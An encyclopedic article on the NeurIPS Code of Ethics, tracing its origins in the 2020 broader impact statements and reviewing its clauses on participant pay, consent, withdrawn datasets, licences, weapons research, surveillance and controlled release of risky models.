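# The NeurIPS Code of Ethics: drafting, contents and reception

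## How NeurIPS came to write a code of ethics

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics is a set of rules and recommendations for researchers who submit papers to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences. NeurIPS adopted it in April 2023. It covers how researchers should treat the people and data in their studies, the harm their results might do, and ways to reduce that harm. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) counts NeurIPS among the top two. Its conditions for accepting a paper therefore matter well beyond the people who attend.

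Papers pass through several layers of review, which NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) describes. That year each reviewer read four to six submissions without knowing who had written them. An area chair oversaw about 20 submissions, led the discussion among their reviewers and proposed a decision. Senior area chairs, each responsible for about seven area chairs, checked those decisions for consistency. The program chairs, who run a single year's selection, then settled the final list with the senior area chairs. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports over 9,000 submissions in 2020.

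Until 2020, NeurIPS had no formal step for considering ethics when it selected papers. In 2016 the foundation behind the conference had a Code of Conduct that dealt with harassment, but no code of ethics. By then, the Association for Computing Machinery and the engineers' body IEEE had long expected their members to accept one. A conference has no members to bind in this way, but it can set conditions for publication. In 2018, as Liu and colleagues recount, Hecht and colleagues proposed one such condition, that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the negative consequences of their work as well as the positive ones.

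### The 2020 statement and the pilot review

In February 2020 NeurIPS announced that every submission would need a broader impact statement, a section on the possible good and bad consequences of the work for society. For very theoretical papers, researchers could write that the section did not apply. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), by the organisers of a workshop at that year's conference, attributes the change to growing concern about harmful computer science research, some of it published at NeurIPS.

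A second novelty was a pilot ethics review. On the form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers had to say whether the broader impact section was adequate and whether the paper raised ethical concerns, such as methods, applications or data that reinforce unfair bias or whose primary purpose is harm or injury. They had to keep any ethical concerns out of their score. If the area chair shared the concern, people with expertise in both ethics and machine learning reviewed the paper again. Iason Gabriel, a researcher in AI ethics, chaired the pilot (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, 2021).

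Only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics advisers, and there were just 13 that year. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the broader impact section or remove problematic datasets. These figures come from the program chairs' analysis, as cited by Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*.

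The evidence from 2020 suggests that NeurIPS could already reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, although Liu and colleagues write that it gained this power only in 2021. The 2020 call for papers, quoted at the time in Ofer's *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), allowed for rejection on ethical grounds. Michael Littman, the communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that final acceptance of a flagged paper was "contingent on the positive assessment" of the ethics reviewers. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) and Prunkl and colleagues both report four rejections on ethical grounds. Those four papers had strong technical reviews, so it is hard to see another reason for rejecting them. The confusion most likely comes from a narrower rule,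 which Prunkl and colleagues also describe, that no paper would be rejected solely because of its broader impact statement.

Reactions to the February announcement were mixed. Roger Grosse, a faculty member at the Vector Institute in Toronto, told his colleagues that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". He suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own impact instead, and argued that social impact should be left to researchers who specialise in it. Joe Redmon, co-creator of the object detection system YOLO, answered that he had given up computer vision research because of what others might do with it. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York and later one of the three chairs of the committee behind the code, told VentureBeat that leaving the question to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility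 as a researcher". She conceded that a machine learning education gave people little vocabulary for the task.

The statements gave both camps some support. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 from the published papers and found an average length of 169 words. Around 10% of papers in effect opted out. The share was 25% among theory papers, so three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though they were allowed not to. Some statements consisted only of the words "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran past 4,300 words. Authors used words for benefits somewhat more often than words for harms. Word counts are a crude measure of candour, but one would expect people who want their paper accepted to emphasise its benefits.

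Prunkl and colleagues had anticipated several of these problems, and two of their points bear directly on the later code. The first concerns when review happens. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on human subjects at a university or company, reviews a project before it starts, whereas a conference sees the finished work, after the data have been collected.

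They also argue that reviewers cannot enforce norms the field has not agreed on. They give the example of a 2015 paper at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. Researchers had measured internet censorship by making thousands of people's browsers around the world test whether websites were reachable, without those people's knowledge or consent. The program committee argued at length, then published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. A similar problem arose when a British research funder had nanoscientists list the risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and some said afterwards that they had felt "out of their depth" for lack of guidance.

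### From guidelines to a code, 2021 to 2023

NeurIPS first addressed the lack of guidance. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the 2021 program chairs reviewed an author survey and the views from the 2020 workshop, and concluded that authors wanted more help with responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. They replaced the compulsory statement with the paper checklist, which had questions about reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. These were much more specific than the old instruction to discuss consequences. For example, authors who had used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, had to say whether they had included the estimated hourly wage. Liu and colleagues found, however, that with the statement no longer compulsory, only 32.9% of the 2021 papers discussed societal impact.

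Meanwhile, the NeurIPS Board gave that year's general chair, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a mandate to form a committee and draft ethics guidelines. Eight people signed the result, *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021). Kate Crawford, Iason Gabriel and Deborah Raji came from AI ethics, Jeanne Fromer and Amanda Levendowski from law, and Samy Bengio and Alina Beygelzimer from machine learning; Ranzato was the eighth. Beygelzimer was also a program chair in 2021, and Bengio and Raji chaired the ethics review, so some of the people who wrote the criteria also applied them.

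The group worked from the guidance that the 2020 ethics reviewers had received. Authors had never seen this guidance, which was one of the main reasons for drafting a code. Bengio and colleagues admit that NeurIPS had been reviewing papers for ethical problems without publicly explaining what counted as one. They cite requests for more structure and transparency from, among others, Prunkl and colleagues and Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), who had analysed a sample of the 2020 statements.

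Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons for having guidelines, which became the two parts of the document. The first was that research used in the real world can affect people's lives, so authors should describe the risks of their work as well as its benefits and consider how to reduce those risks. The second was that doing research carries some obligations regardless of its later effects. For example, authors who use data from people should explain how the data were obtained and whether those people consented. The group expected disagreement about how serious a given problem was and thought this could be productive. They wrote that ethics reviews that year were to be "educational, not prohibitive".

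The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the other conference that Hawkins and Mittelstadt studied, introduced a code of ethics in 2021. NeurIPS released the first draft of a provisional code in 2022. That year's ethics review chairs presented the code as a more thorough statement of what the conference expected in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022).

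The draft came with one practical change. When ethics reviewers found plagiarism or another breach of research integrity, the case now went to the program chairs. In 2021 the review form had mistakenly listed plagiarism among the ethical issues, so ethics reviewers had received cases they were not supposed to handle.

The same chairs were wary of anything too strict because laws and ethical standards differ between countries and many researchers have no IRB. They preferred educating authors through norms to penalizing them. They also noted that people had asked on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing, whether ethical problems alone could be a reason to reject a technically sound paper. Reviewers and authors still did not know the answer two years after the four rejections of 2020.

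NeurIPS adopted the Code of Ethics in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, the committee's chairs, Bengio, Sasha Luccioni and Raji, described it as the product of a multi-year effort and an initial version, open to revision as the field changes. They argued that researchers can often reduce harm through fairly ordinary improvements, such as documenting their work better and releasing models and datasets more deliberately. All eight people from 2021 took part. The newcomers were Luccioni, as a chair, and Corinna Cortes, Thomas Dietterich, Barbara Engelhardt, William Isaac, Jason Millar, Shakir Mohamed, Nyalleng Moorosi and Alice Oh. The ethics guidelines stayed in use alongside the code. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* made the code the "minimal standard" for every paper and the guidelines the longer explanation.

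### The adopted text

The code has a preamble and four parts. The first part concerns the research process and has two items on human participants and five on data. The second lists eight areas in which research might harm society, including safety, surveillance and the environment. The third lists seven measures for reducing harm, from documentation to controlled release of risky models. The fourth, on violations, is only a few lines long. In it, NeurIPS gives an address for reports, reserves the right to reject the presentation of work that violates the code, and reminds contributors that funders and employers may have their own rules.

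A separate document, the *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Code of Conduct*, governs people's behaviour, including harassment, bullying, disruption of talks, fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. It binds everyone at the conference, including sponsors and volunteers, whereas the Code of Ethics addresses submitting authors and members of the program and organising committees. The Code of Conduct also carries heavier penalties. Organisers can expel an offender, bar that person from future conferences, or inform an employer, a funder or the police, and the offender can appeal. The only sanction NeurIPS names under the Code of Ethics is rejection. The two codes overlap slightly, as the preamble of the Code of Ethics assigns reproducibility to the Code of Conduct, but reproducibility also appears among the seven measures in the Code of Ethics.

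Within the Code of Ethics, clauses come in four strengths:

| Strength | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal. |
| "Must" | Researchers who hire crowdworkers must respect the minimum hourly rate where the work takes place. |
| "Should" | Researchers should describe their dataset or model in a structured template. |
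| "Should consider" | Researchers should consider whether their work will produce substantial amounts of greenhouse gases. |

The four strengths of wording are unevenly spread. Outside the preamble, the word "must" occurs only in clauses on participants and data, while five of the eight areas of societal harm open with "should consider". This makes some sense, because researchers decide what to pay annotators but have little control over how others use a published algorithm. NeurIPS acknowledges in its reviewer guidelines that most papers present general-purpose methods, and that ethical problems tend to appear only in applications, often after the work of many papers has accumulated. Some clauses fall between the four strengths, such as the one in which NeurIPS "strongly discourage[s]" work that could be used to deny people certain rights. In the preamble, NeurIPS also describes the whole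 code as practices that authors and committee members "must" adopt, which is hard to reconcile with the softer wording later.

Authors encounter the code mainly through the paper checklist, where they report their own compliance. The version in use in 2026 includes a question on whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the Code of Ethics. Authors who answer no should explain the special circumstances; "N/A" means that the authors have not reviewed the code. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of reproducibility, reprints the checklist with its answers. It answers yes to this question and adds one sentence stating that its authors reviewed and followed the code. A reviewer could in principle check a yes against the wages reported in the paper when a clause concerns minimum pay, but when a clause begins "should consider", a yes shows only that the authors say they thought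 about it.

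## What the code asks about research participants and data

The 2026 main track handbook reprints the code's seven clauses on participants and data unchanged (NeurIPS, 2026). The five clauses on data apply to internal datasets as well as public ones.

| Clause | What authors have to do | Strength | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair wages | Compensate participants appropriately; pay crowdworkers and contractors at least the local minimum hourly rate | "Must" | None |
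| Human participants | Go through their institution's review process, such as an IRB | "Required" | An equivalent informal review where no formal process exists |
| Privacy | Minimise the exposure of personally identifiable information | "Should" | Informed consent from the people concerned |
| Consent | Ask for explicit consent when creating a dataset about real people | "Should" | An explanation of why they were unable to |
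| Deprecated datasets | Check that a dataset is still available; stop using it if its creators have withdrawn it | "Should" | Audit or critical assessment |
| Copyright and fair use | Respect the terms of datasets that have a defined licence | "Must" | None |
| Representative evaluation | Assess and report how well a dataset represents its intended population | "Should" | None |

### Pay

NeurIPS sets an hourly minimum for work that researchers often buy by the task, so compliance depends on an honest estimate of how long the task takes. If a researcher pays $0.12 per image for labelling and a worker needs 90 seconds for each, the worker earns $4.80 an hour. To meet the US federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour since 2009, the researcher would have to pay at least $0.19 per image. Even then, someone who takes two minutes per image would earn only $5.70 an hour.

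The relevant minimum is that of "the region where the work is carried out", so it can differ from worker to worker. A researcher has to pay 32 pence for the same image in the UK, where the minimum for people aged 21 and over has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026. In a region with a minimum of $2 an hour, 5 cents would be enough. Researchers can either set a single price based on the highest minimum among the workers' regions or recruit and pay region by region.

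In the 2026 template for its paper checklist, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that under the code workers "should" get at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". The code itself uses "must" and "region". The change from "region" to "country" matters in the United States, where many states set a higher minimum wage than the federal one. "Data collector" could also mean the researcher. For an American researcher hiring in the $2 region, that reading raises the price per image from 5 cents to 19. The checklist cites the code as its authority, so the code's wording ought to prevail, but an author who reads only the checklist will not know that the two differ.

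There is a case for paying at least the minimum wage where the researcher is, as *Responsible Research with Crowds* (Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2018) advises. Rochelle LaPlante, one of its authors, is a professional crowdworker. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) suggests considering both the researcher's and the participants' locations, and paying more if the work carries risks. Paying the higher of the two minimum wages satisfies every version of the rule.

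Checklist answers from 2026 show how hard it is to judge compliance from outside. The raters in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, earned £9 an hour through the recruitment platform Prolific. That is below the minimum wage in Britain but well above it in many other countries, and the answer doesn't say where the raters worked. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) used six unpaid volunteers as annotators. The paper could still answer yes to the question on pay, because NeurIPS has dropped its question about the hourly wage and now asks only for "details about compensation (if any)". Unpaid annotation is hard to reconcile with the code's requirement that all participants receive appropriate compensation, unless no pay can count as appropriate.

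Dataset documentation often doesn't mention pay. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the papers, datasheets and websites of 114 datasets containing human voices. Just over half of the crowdsourced datasets reported anything about compensation, and most of those reported only whether contributors had been compensated.

### Review of studies with human participants

The clause on human participants applies when researchers, or a system they are studying, interact directly with people. Authors must then use their institution's review process, usually an IRB, but many of them don't have one. Hawkins and Mittelstadt cite a count of over 80 countries with processes similar to the American one, so many countries have none. American boards also oversee only research on "human subjects" as federal regulations define them. The 2022 ethics review chairs therefore did not require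 anyone to use an IRB (Luccioni and colleagues).

Where no formal process exists, the code accepts an informal review by peers or within the organisation. The 2023 reviewer guidelines add that authors should state which kind of review they used and, if it was informal, explain how they protected participants and who oversaw the project. This seems fair, since a strict IRB rule would shut out researchers because of where they work. But it gives reviewers less to rely on, because an informal review could be a chat with a colleague, whereas an IRB has some independence from the project.

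Some authors appear to skip review by an IRB or an equivalent body. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) answers "N/A" to the IRB question because it says its human annotation was "innocuous". *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) gives the same answer for what it calls "minimal-risk internal research", and states that its authors obtained neither IRB approval nor an equivalent. "N/A" on this question means that a paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects, and the *Playbook* recommends that a board decide whether a project is exempt, though both papers may well be right about the risk. By contrast, an IRB at Peking University approved the annotation for *InterMT* (2025), for which the team employed 30 people full time, on a five-day week under local labour law.

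It is unclear how often machine learning authors skip ethics review. The closest recent evidence comes from visualisation research. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) checked papers from the field's 2024 and 2025 conferences for statements on ethics approval and informed consent. The study measured reporting, so the figure in its title may include papers that had approval but did not mention it.

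### Faces from public web pages

If a team collects 100,000 faces from public web pages to train a face recognition system, the people in the photos have not agreed to take part. The code's clause on human participants probably does not apply, since the team never interacts with them. An IRB may take the same view. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched a scraped dataset for passports, credit cards and children's faces. Their IRB did not consider this human subjects research, because the data came from the web.

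The remaining clauses cover consent and privacy. Under the consent clause, the team should ask for explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". It could write that most of the pages gave no contact details and that tracing 100,000 people was not feasible. NeurIPS sets no standard for the explanation, so a sentence like this would probably be enough. But the team could not say it was "unable" to ask if the photos came from university staff pages with an email address under each face.

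The reviewer guidelines go further. If data come from a public forum, reviewers should consider whether its users were asked for consent "and, if not, why?" Authors who did not get permission should also explain why using the data might still be ethically appropriate. The difficulty of tracing people explains why nobody asked them, but it does not show that using their faces is acceptable. The guidelines also refer to permission from the "data owner", who may not be the person the data describe. As Hong and colleagues point out, the owner of a photo is typically the photographer, and the person in it may not know that it is online. One image they found came from a news article about a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the photo and their name to a reporter, but that did not amount to consent to training a model.

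The privacy clause is harder for this team to satisfy. Its only exception is informed consent, so even a good explanation of why consent was impossible does not help. The team should still minimise the exposure of identifiable information by deleting names and restricting access, but it cannot blur the faces without making the dataset useless for face recognition. The clause only uses the word "should", so NeurIPS could still accept the paper.

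Curators can blur faces in datasets that serve other purposes, though blurring works imperfectly. DataComp CommonPool, the dataset that Hong and colleagues examined, has 12.8 billion captioned images and was introduced in a 2023 paper in the NeurIPS datasets track. Its curators ran a face detector over the images so that the download script would blur every detected face. From a random sample of 12.8 million images, Hong and colleagues estimated that the detector had missed at least 100 million faces in the whole set. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the published face locations make it easier to extract faces.

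An opt-out is weaker still, because people first have to find out that they are in the dataset. Website owners can tell crawlers not to scrape their sites, but CommonPool draws on snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to restrict scraping for AI. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a later audit of the same dataset, examined how image owners and website owners signal whether they consent.

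Giving notice is sometimes a reasonable substitute for consent. NeurIPS gave notice of its 2021 experiment, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. An IRB did not require authors' explicit consent but asked the organisers to announce the experiment in the call for papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Researchers who scrape photos have no comparable way to reach the people pictured.

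Hutiri and colleagues found that documentation for datasets that were scraped or derived from older ones almost never mentioned consent or privacy. They counted a dataset as covering consent if its documentation met any one of nine criteria, so a strict test does not explain the result. Scraping was the main source of very large speech datasets. One exception was Common Voice, to which volunteers had contributed more than 30,000 hours of recordings.

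The clause on representative data is easier to meet, because authors only have to assess and report how well their data match the intended population. A dataset of faces from one city is acceptable if the authors describe it that way. They would need evidence to call a dataset diverse, and collecting the faces from the web would not be enough. The celebrities named in CommonPool's captions and images, for example, came mostly from the United States and Britain.

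NeurIPS had dealt with these problems before it adopted the code. In the 2022 datasets track, reviewers flagged 81 papers for ethics review, and 31 of them had confirmed problems. Consent, privacy, biometrics and web scraping all came up. Luccioni and colleagues classed two cases as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only in the four severe cases, and the track chairs had the final say. Ethics reviewers often recommended only better documentation.

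NeurIPS has since asked for more of this documentation. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that every dataset submission must describe its limitations, biases and intended uses in a machine-readable file. The fields listed in the hosting guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) include sensitive personal information and annotator demographics, but none is specifically for consent or pay. NeurIPS still leaves consent to reviewers, and its 2026 reviewing guidelines for the track tell them to flag a paper if, for example, they are unsure whether a dataset respects privacy and consent (NeurIPS, 2026).

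### Withdrawn datasets

The clause on deprecated datasets addresses a problem that the program chairs discovered late in the 2021 review, when they searched the submissions for the names of common withdrawn datasets and found papers using them that nobody had flagged. Bengio and colleagues name DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images as examples. Tiny Images' creators at MIT and New York University had taken it offline because it contained racist and sexist labels and pornographic images, and had asked researchers to delete their copies (VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*). In 2022 NeurIPS added a list of deprecated datasets that authors and reviewers could check.

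Some researchers may not have known that the datasets they used had been withdrawn. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes research tracing six popular datasets that stayed in use after their withdrawal, and blames poor communication by those who withdrew them. Withdrawn data also survive in copies. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or datasets derived from it, and at least 116 used a derived dataset.

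A rule about datasets "taken down by the original author" does not clearly cover a derived dataset that someone else maintains. NeurIPS settled one such case in its 2023 reviewer guidelines by naming the derived dataset DukeMTMC-ReID as one that submissions should not use. For the 2026 datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) also requires datasets inside a collection to meet the same availability and documentation rules as the collection itself.

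The exception for audits allows researchers to study the problems with a withdrawn dataset. For example, they may count the offensive labels in Tiny Images, but they should not train a new classifier on it just to compare the score with older results.

Withdrawal can also be temporary. The developers of LAION-5B, a set of five billion images with captions, took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024 they released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the material he had detected. On a plain reading of the clause, authors may train on the new version but not the old one. The checklist asks authors to state which version of a dataset they used, which helps show whether they followed the clause.

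### Licences and national law

The copyright clause requires authors to respect the terms of datasets that have defined licences. In the same sentence, NeurIPS concedes that norms on copyright and fair use are still changing. A dataset's licence may cover very little. CommonPool's curators released a table of links and captions under a licence that permits commercial use, but the licence does not cover the images themselves. A researcher can comply with it fully and still train on photos whose owners never licensed them. Under the checklist, authors who use scraped data should also state the source's copyright and terms of service.

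Licences are also hard to find. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. NeurIPS allows for this with existing datasets. Its template gives "we were unable to find the license" as an example of a proper justification for answering no. NeurIPS is stricter about new ones. Authors in the datasets track have had to specify a valid licence since 2022, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025).

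A more basic objection is that copyright and privacy law differ by country, so one international standard cannot be fair to everyone. In 2022, reviewers disagreed about whether authors could download data from public repositories to train models. NeurIPS largely accepts the objection. Its 2023 guidelines suggest that, where copyright is a strong concern, reviewers check whether authors have confirmed that they comply with the law of their own country. In the code, NeurIPS recommends that authors learn about regional law, for instance from a law school clinic. It asks authors for more information if they could not comply with the law because of human rights violations, such as restrictions on freedom of expression.

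This avoids imposing one country's law on everyone, but the same dataset can then be lawful for one team and unlawful for another. Hong and colleagues note that the privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt publicly available information, while the European Union's data protection regulation covers essentially all personal data. A team collecting faces from the web could therefore have different duties in San Francisco and Paris. Reviewers would often not know which law applied, because NeurIPS tells authors to stay anonymous when they mention the laws of their jurisdiction.

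## What the code says about harmful uses of research

The clauses on societal harm are less strict than those on participants and data. The general rule is that authors should "transparently communicate" the known or anticipated consequences of their work, for instance in the checklist or a separate section of the paper. NeurIPS then lists eight areas of particular concern.

| Area | What authors should do |
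|---|---|
| Safety | Consider whether people could use the technology to harm, injure or kill, including through side effects and misuse |
| Security | Consider whether applications could open vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents; if so, recommend or build protections |
| Discrimination | Consider whether the technology could exclude people or affect their access to services such as healthcare, education or credit |
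| Surveillance | Consult local law before collecting or analysing bulk surveillance data; do not use surveillance to predict protected traits or endanger people |
| Deception and harassment | Communicate whether the approach could help with fraud, harassment, hate speech, political manipulation or impersonating public figures |
| Environment | Consider effects such as more fossil fuel extraction or substantial greenhouse gas emissions |
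| Human rights | Keep out of circulation any work that builds upon or facilitates illegal activity; avoid work that could deny people rights such as privacy, speech or liberty |
| Bias and fairness | Consider suspected biases in models and datasets, and inspect them |

Most of these clauses let authors publish once they have considered or disclosed a risk. If a voice cloning method could help a fraudster pose as someone's relative, its authors satisfy the deception clause by disclosing that risk. The environment clause requires even less. In the 2026 checklist, NeurIPS tells authors to report the computing power used for each experiment and estimate the total, but does not require them to convert the total into emissions.

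Two clauses prohibit research outright. NeurIPS does not accept a narrow category of weapons research, work "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". It also prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity", which covers a very broad range of research.

### Weapons

Suppose NeurIPS receives three papers. The first presents a faster general method for recognising objects in video, the second adapts that method to find armoured vehicles in drone footage, and the third presents a system that picks whichever strike would kill the most people.

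Researchers who publish a general method only have to consider foreseeable ways in which it could injure or kill. Military use is certainly foreseeable. When Redmon gave up computer vision research, he cited "military applications and privacy concerns", according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). In 2025, Breaking Defense reported that most of the algorithms guiding Ukraine's drones on their final approach derive from free open-source models. Developers can retrain their models with data from the battlefield or social media, and the drones can lock on to targets up to 2 km away, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the think tank CSIS. More than 70 systems use AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to *Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry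 of Defence. None of this would make the object recognition paper unacceptable, because it was written for a different purpose.

The vehicle detector is harder to classify. Its purpose is military, and a drone that hits its target more often is deadlier in the ordinary sense. But the detector's authors could say that their goal was accuracy, resistance to jamming or telling tanks from buses, and they might well mean it. NeurIPS defines neither "primary goal" nor "lethality", so reviewers have to rely largely on how authors describe their own work. If the same team left out the drone strike and submitted a paper on detecting small vehicles in aerial images, the ban would not apply.

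The strike-picking system is therefore the only clear case for rejection. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) reserves rejection for gross violations of the code. Few authors are likely to state such a goal openly. The narrow wording is still defensible, because a ban on everything useful to an army would cover much of machine learning, and many researchers would consider it legitimate to help a country defend itself.

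In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS asks a much wider question about research: "could it be integrated into weapons or weapons systems?" The answer is yes for all three papers, but that only calls for discussion. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* gives the misuse of autonomous weapons as an example of a concern that might send a paper to ethics review. The ethics reviewer then judges whether the risk is real and whether the authors have done enough to address it. The authors need not have resolved it completely. The vehicle detector paper would probably go to ethics review.

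The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code, but they do not explicitly ban weapons research. ICML's *Research Ethics* says that papers on applications such as weapons should discuss the risks thoughtfully.

### Illegal activity

The ban on work that facilitates illegal activity is not limited to work with that "primary goal". Some tools, for example, disguise web traffic so that people can read sites their government blocks. Where the law forbids these tools, anyone who uses one commits an offence, and a paper that presents one helps them do it. Read literally, the clause prohibits that paper, even though NeurIPS discourages work that could deny people freedom of speech in the same sentence of the code.

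The code makes an allowance for authors who could not comply with the law because of human rights violations. This suits a researcher who lives under the censorship, but it fits less well if the team works in a country where the tool is legal, because only the tool's users have broken the law. NeurIPS does not specify which country's law applies. Its 2023 guidelines acknowledge only that conduct can be illegal in one country and legal in another. A cautious team could answer no to the checklist question on the code and explain the special circumstances.

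NeurIPS probably does not intend the literal reading. Theft and fraud are illegal practically everywhere, yet the deception clause only requires authors to communicate whether their approach could facilitate them. The code also has a rule for publishing security vulnerabilities, although publishing them can help attackers as well as defenders. Both clauses would be pointless if NeurIPS banned all work that might make a crime easier.

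The clause is worded so broadly that a reviewer who objects to a paper for other reasons could cite it. A more sensible reading, though narrower than the wording, is that the ban covers only work that depends on breaking the law or is mainly useful for crime, with an exception for laws that violate human rights. The censorship tool would be acceptable under that reading.

The word "circulation" also covers more than a conference can control. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints before and during review, so a prohibited paper may be public before any reviewer opens it.

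### Two versions of the surveillance clause

The surveillance clause comes close to a third prohibition, and NeurIPS had two versions of it online in spring 2026. NeurIPS wrote on the code's public page that surveillance should not be used to predict "protected categories", and in the main track handbook it spelled these out as "gender, race, sexuality, or other protected characteristics". A later version of the handbook, V2026.3, keeps the longer wording.

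The difference matters most where national law protects fewer groups. A researcher in a country that does not protect sexual orientation could take "protected categories" to exclude it, but could not read the handbook that way. The checklist links to the public page, so authors who declare that they conform "in every respect" may have seen only the vaguer version. Neither version mentions immigration status or criminal profiling, which the 2023 guidelines give as examples of harmful surveillance.

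ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the EU AI Act where it applies, and lists the practices the act bans. These include using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

### Measures to reduce harm

NeurIPS also proposes ways to reduce the harm. Authors should document models and datasets in structured templates, such as a model card, which records what a model is for and how well it performs. They should store personal data securely, with stronger protection for biometric and medical data. Anyone who releases a model or dataset should give it a licence that states its intended use and limitations. Some popular open-source licences, such as the MIT licence, do not restrict use, so a team that wants to prohibit face surveillance would need a different one. A restrictive licence is unlikely to stop a fraudster, though it may deter a company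 that takes legal advice.

NeurIPS recommends controlled release for models with a high risk of misuse or dual use, where work done for a good purpose also serves a harmful one. For example, users might have to accept a code of conduct before getting access. The checklist adds safety filters as an option and lists pre-trained language models and image generators among the risky cases. NeurIPS asks only for a "best faith effort".

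Under the code, authors who expose a vulnerability in a system should follow its owner's disclosure procedures. This usually means telling the owner privately and allowing time for a fix before publication. The 2023 guidelines add that a paper presenting a new attack should include defences, as is standard in computer security. The disclosure rule works well for a flaw in one company's product, but less well if the owner has no procedure or the attack works on many companies' models.

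Controlled release can conflict with two of the other measures, access for auditors and reproducibility. Authors who release a model should provide the code, weights and settings that outsiders need to examine it, and every submission should include enough information to reproduce its results. A paper that describes a risky model well enough for another laboratory to rebuild it also allows anyone else with enough computing power to do so.

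NeurIPS eases the conflict by being flexible about reproducibility. The handbook accepts descriptions of the code as well as the code itself. The checklist allows authors to offer access to a hosted model, even one limited to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". This is a reasonable solution for a model that people can query online, but it does not help when the test material is itself dangerous, as with detailed questions about biological weapons.

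*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) addresses papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough, for instance because outside testers found that it gave no dangerous help with weapons. Such claims often appear without the test protocol or the threshold for "dangerous". It proposes that authors publish their test material by default. If that were too risky, a confidential panel would examine the material and state publicly whether it was adequate. Authors who could not show the material even to the panel could mention the result as context, but could not base the paper's main contribution on it.

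This proposal would keep dangerous material private without requiring readers to take a safety claim on trust, but it would be slow to scale. The panel would have five to seven members with no ties to AI companies, and the pilot would cover at most five papers per conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few reviewers are qualified and that some of those have ties to the companies under review. The proposal also would not settle how much to publish about a risky system, such as an image generator, when its authors make no claim about its safety.

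### General methods and cumulative effects

In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS expects authors to discuss potential harm, and what else they should do depends on where the risk comes from. A broader objection is that asking each team about the consequences of its work may produce little more than guesses, since most papers present general methods whose effects are indirect and cumulative.

Under the guidelines, authors should supply defences when the potential harm comes from the method, as with a new attack. If a harmful application is incidental to the contribution, they should replace it, for example by swapping ethnicity classification for bird classification, but still note the possible misuse. If the application is inseparable from the contribution, as when a system reconstructs a face from a voice, reviewers should ask whether the scientific merits outweigh the potential harm.

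Under the checklist, authors need to point out a negative application only if their work has a "direct path" to it. A paper on a better image generator might therefore mention deepfakes, but one on a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not. ICML similarly accepts that speculative uses of general methods may fall outside the scope of a paper.

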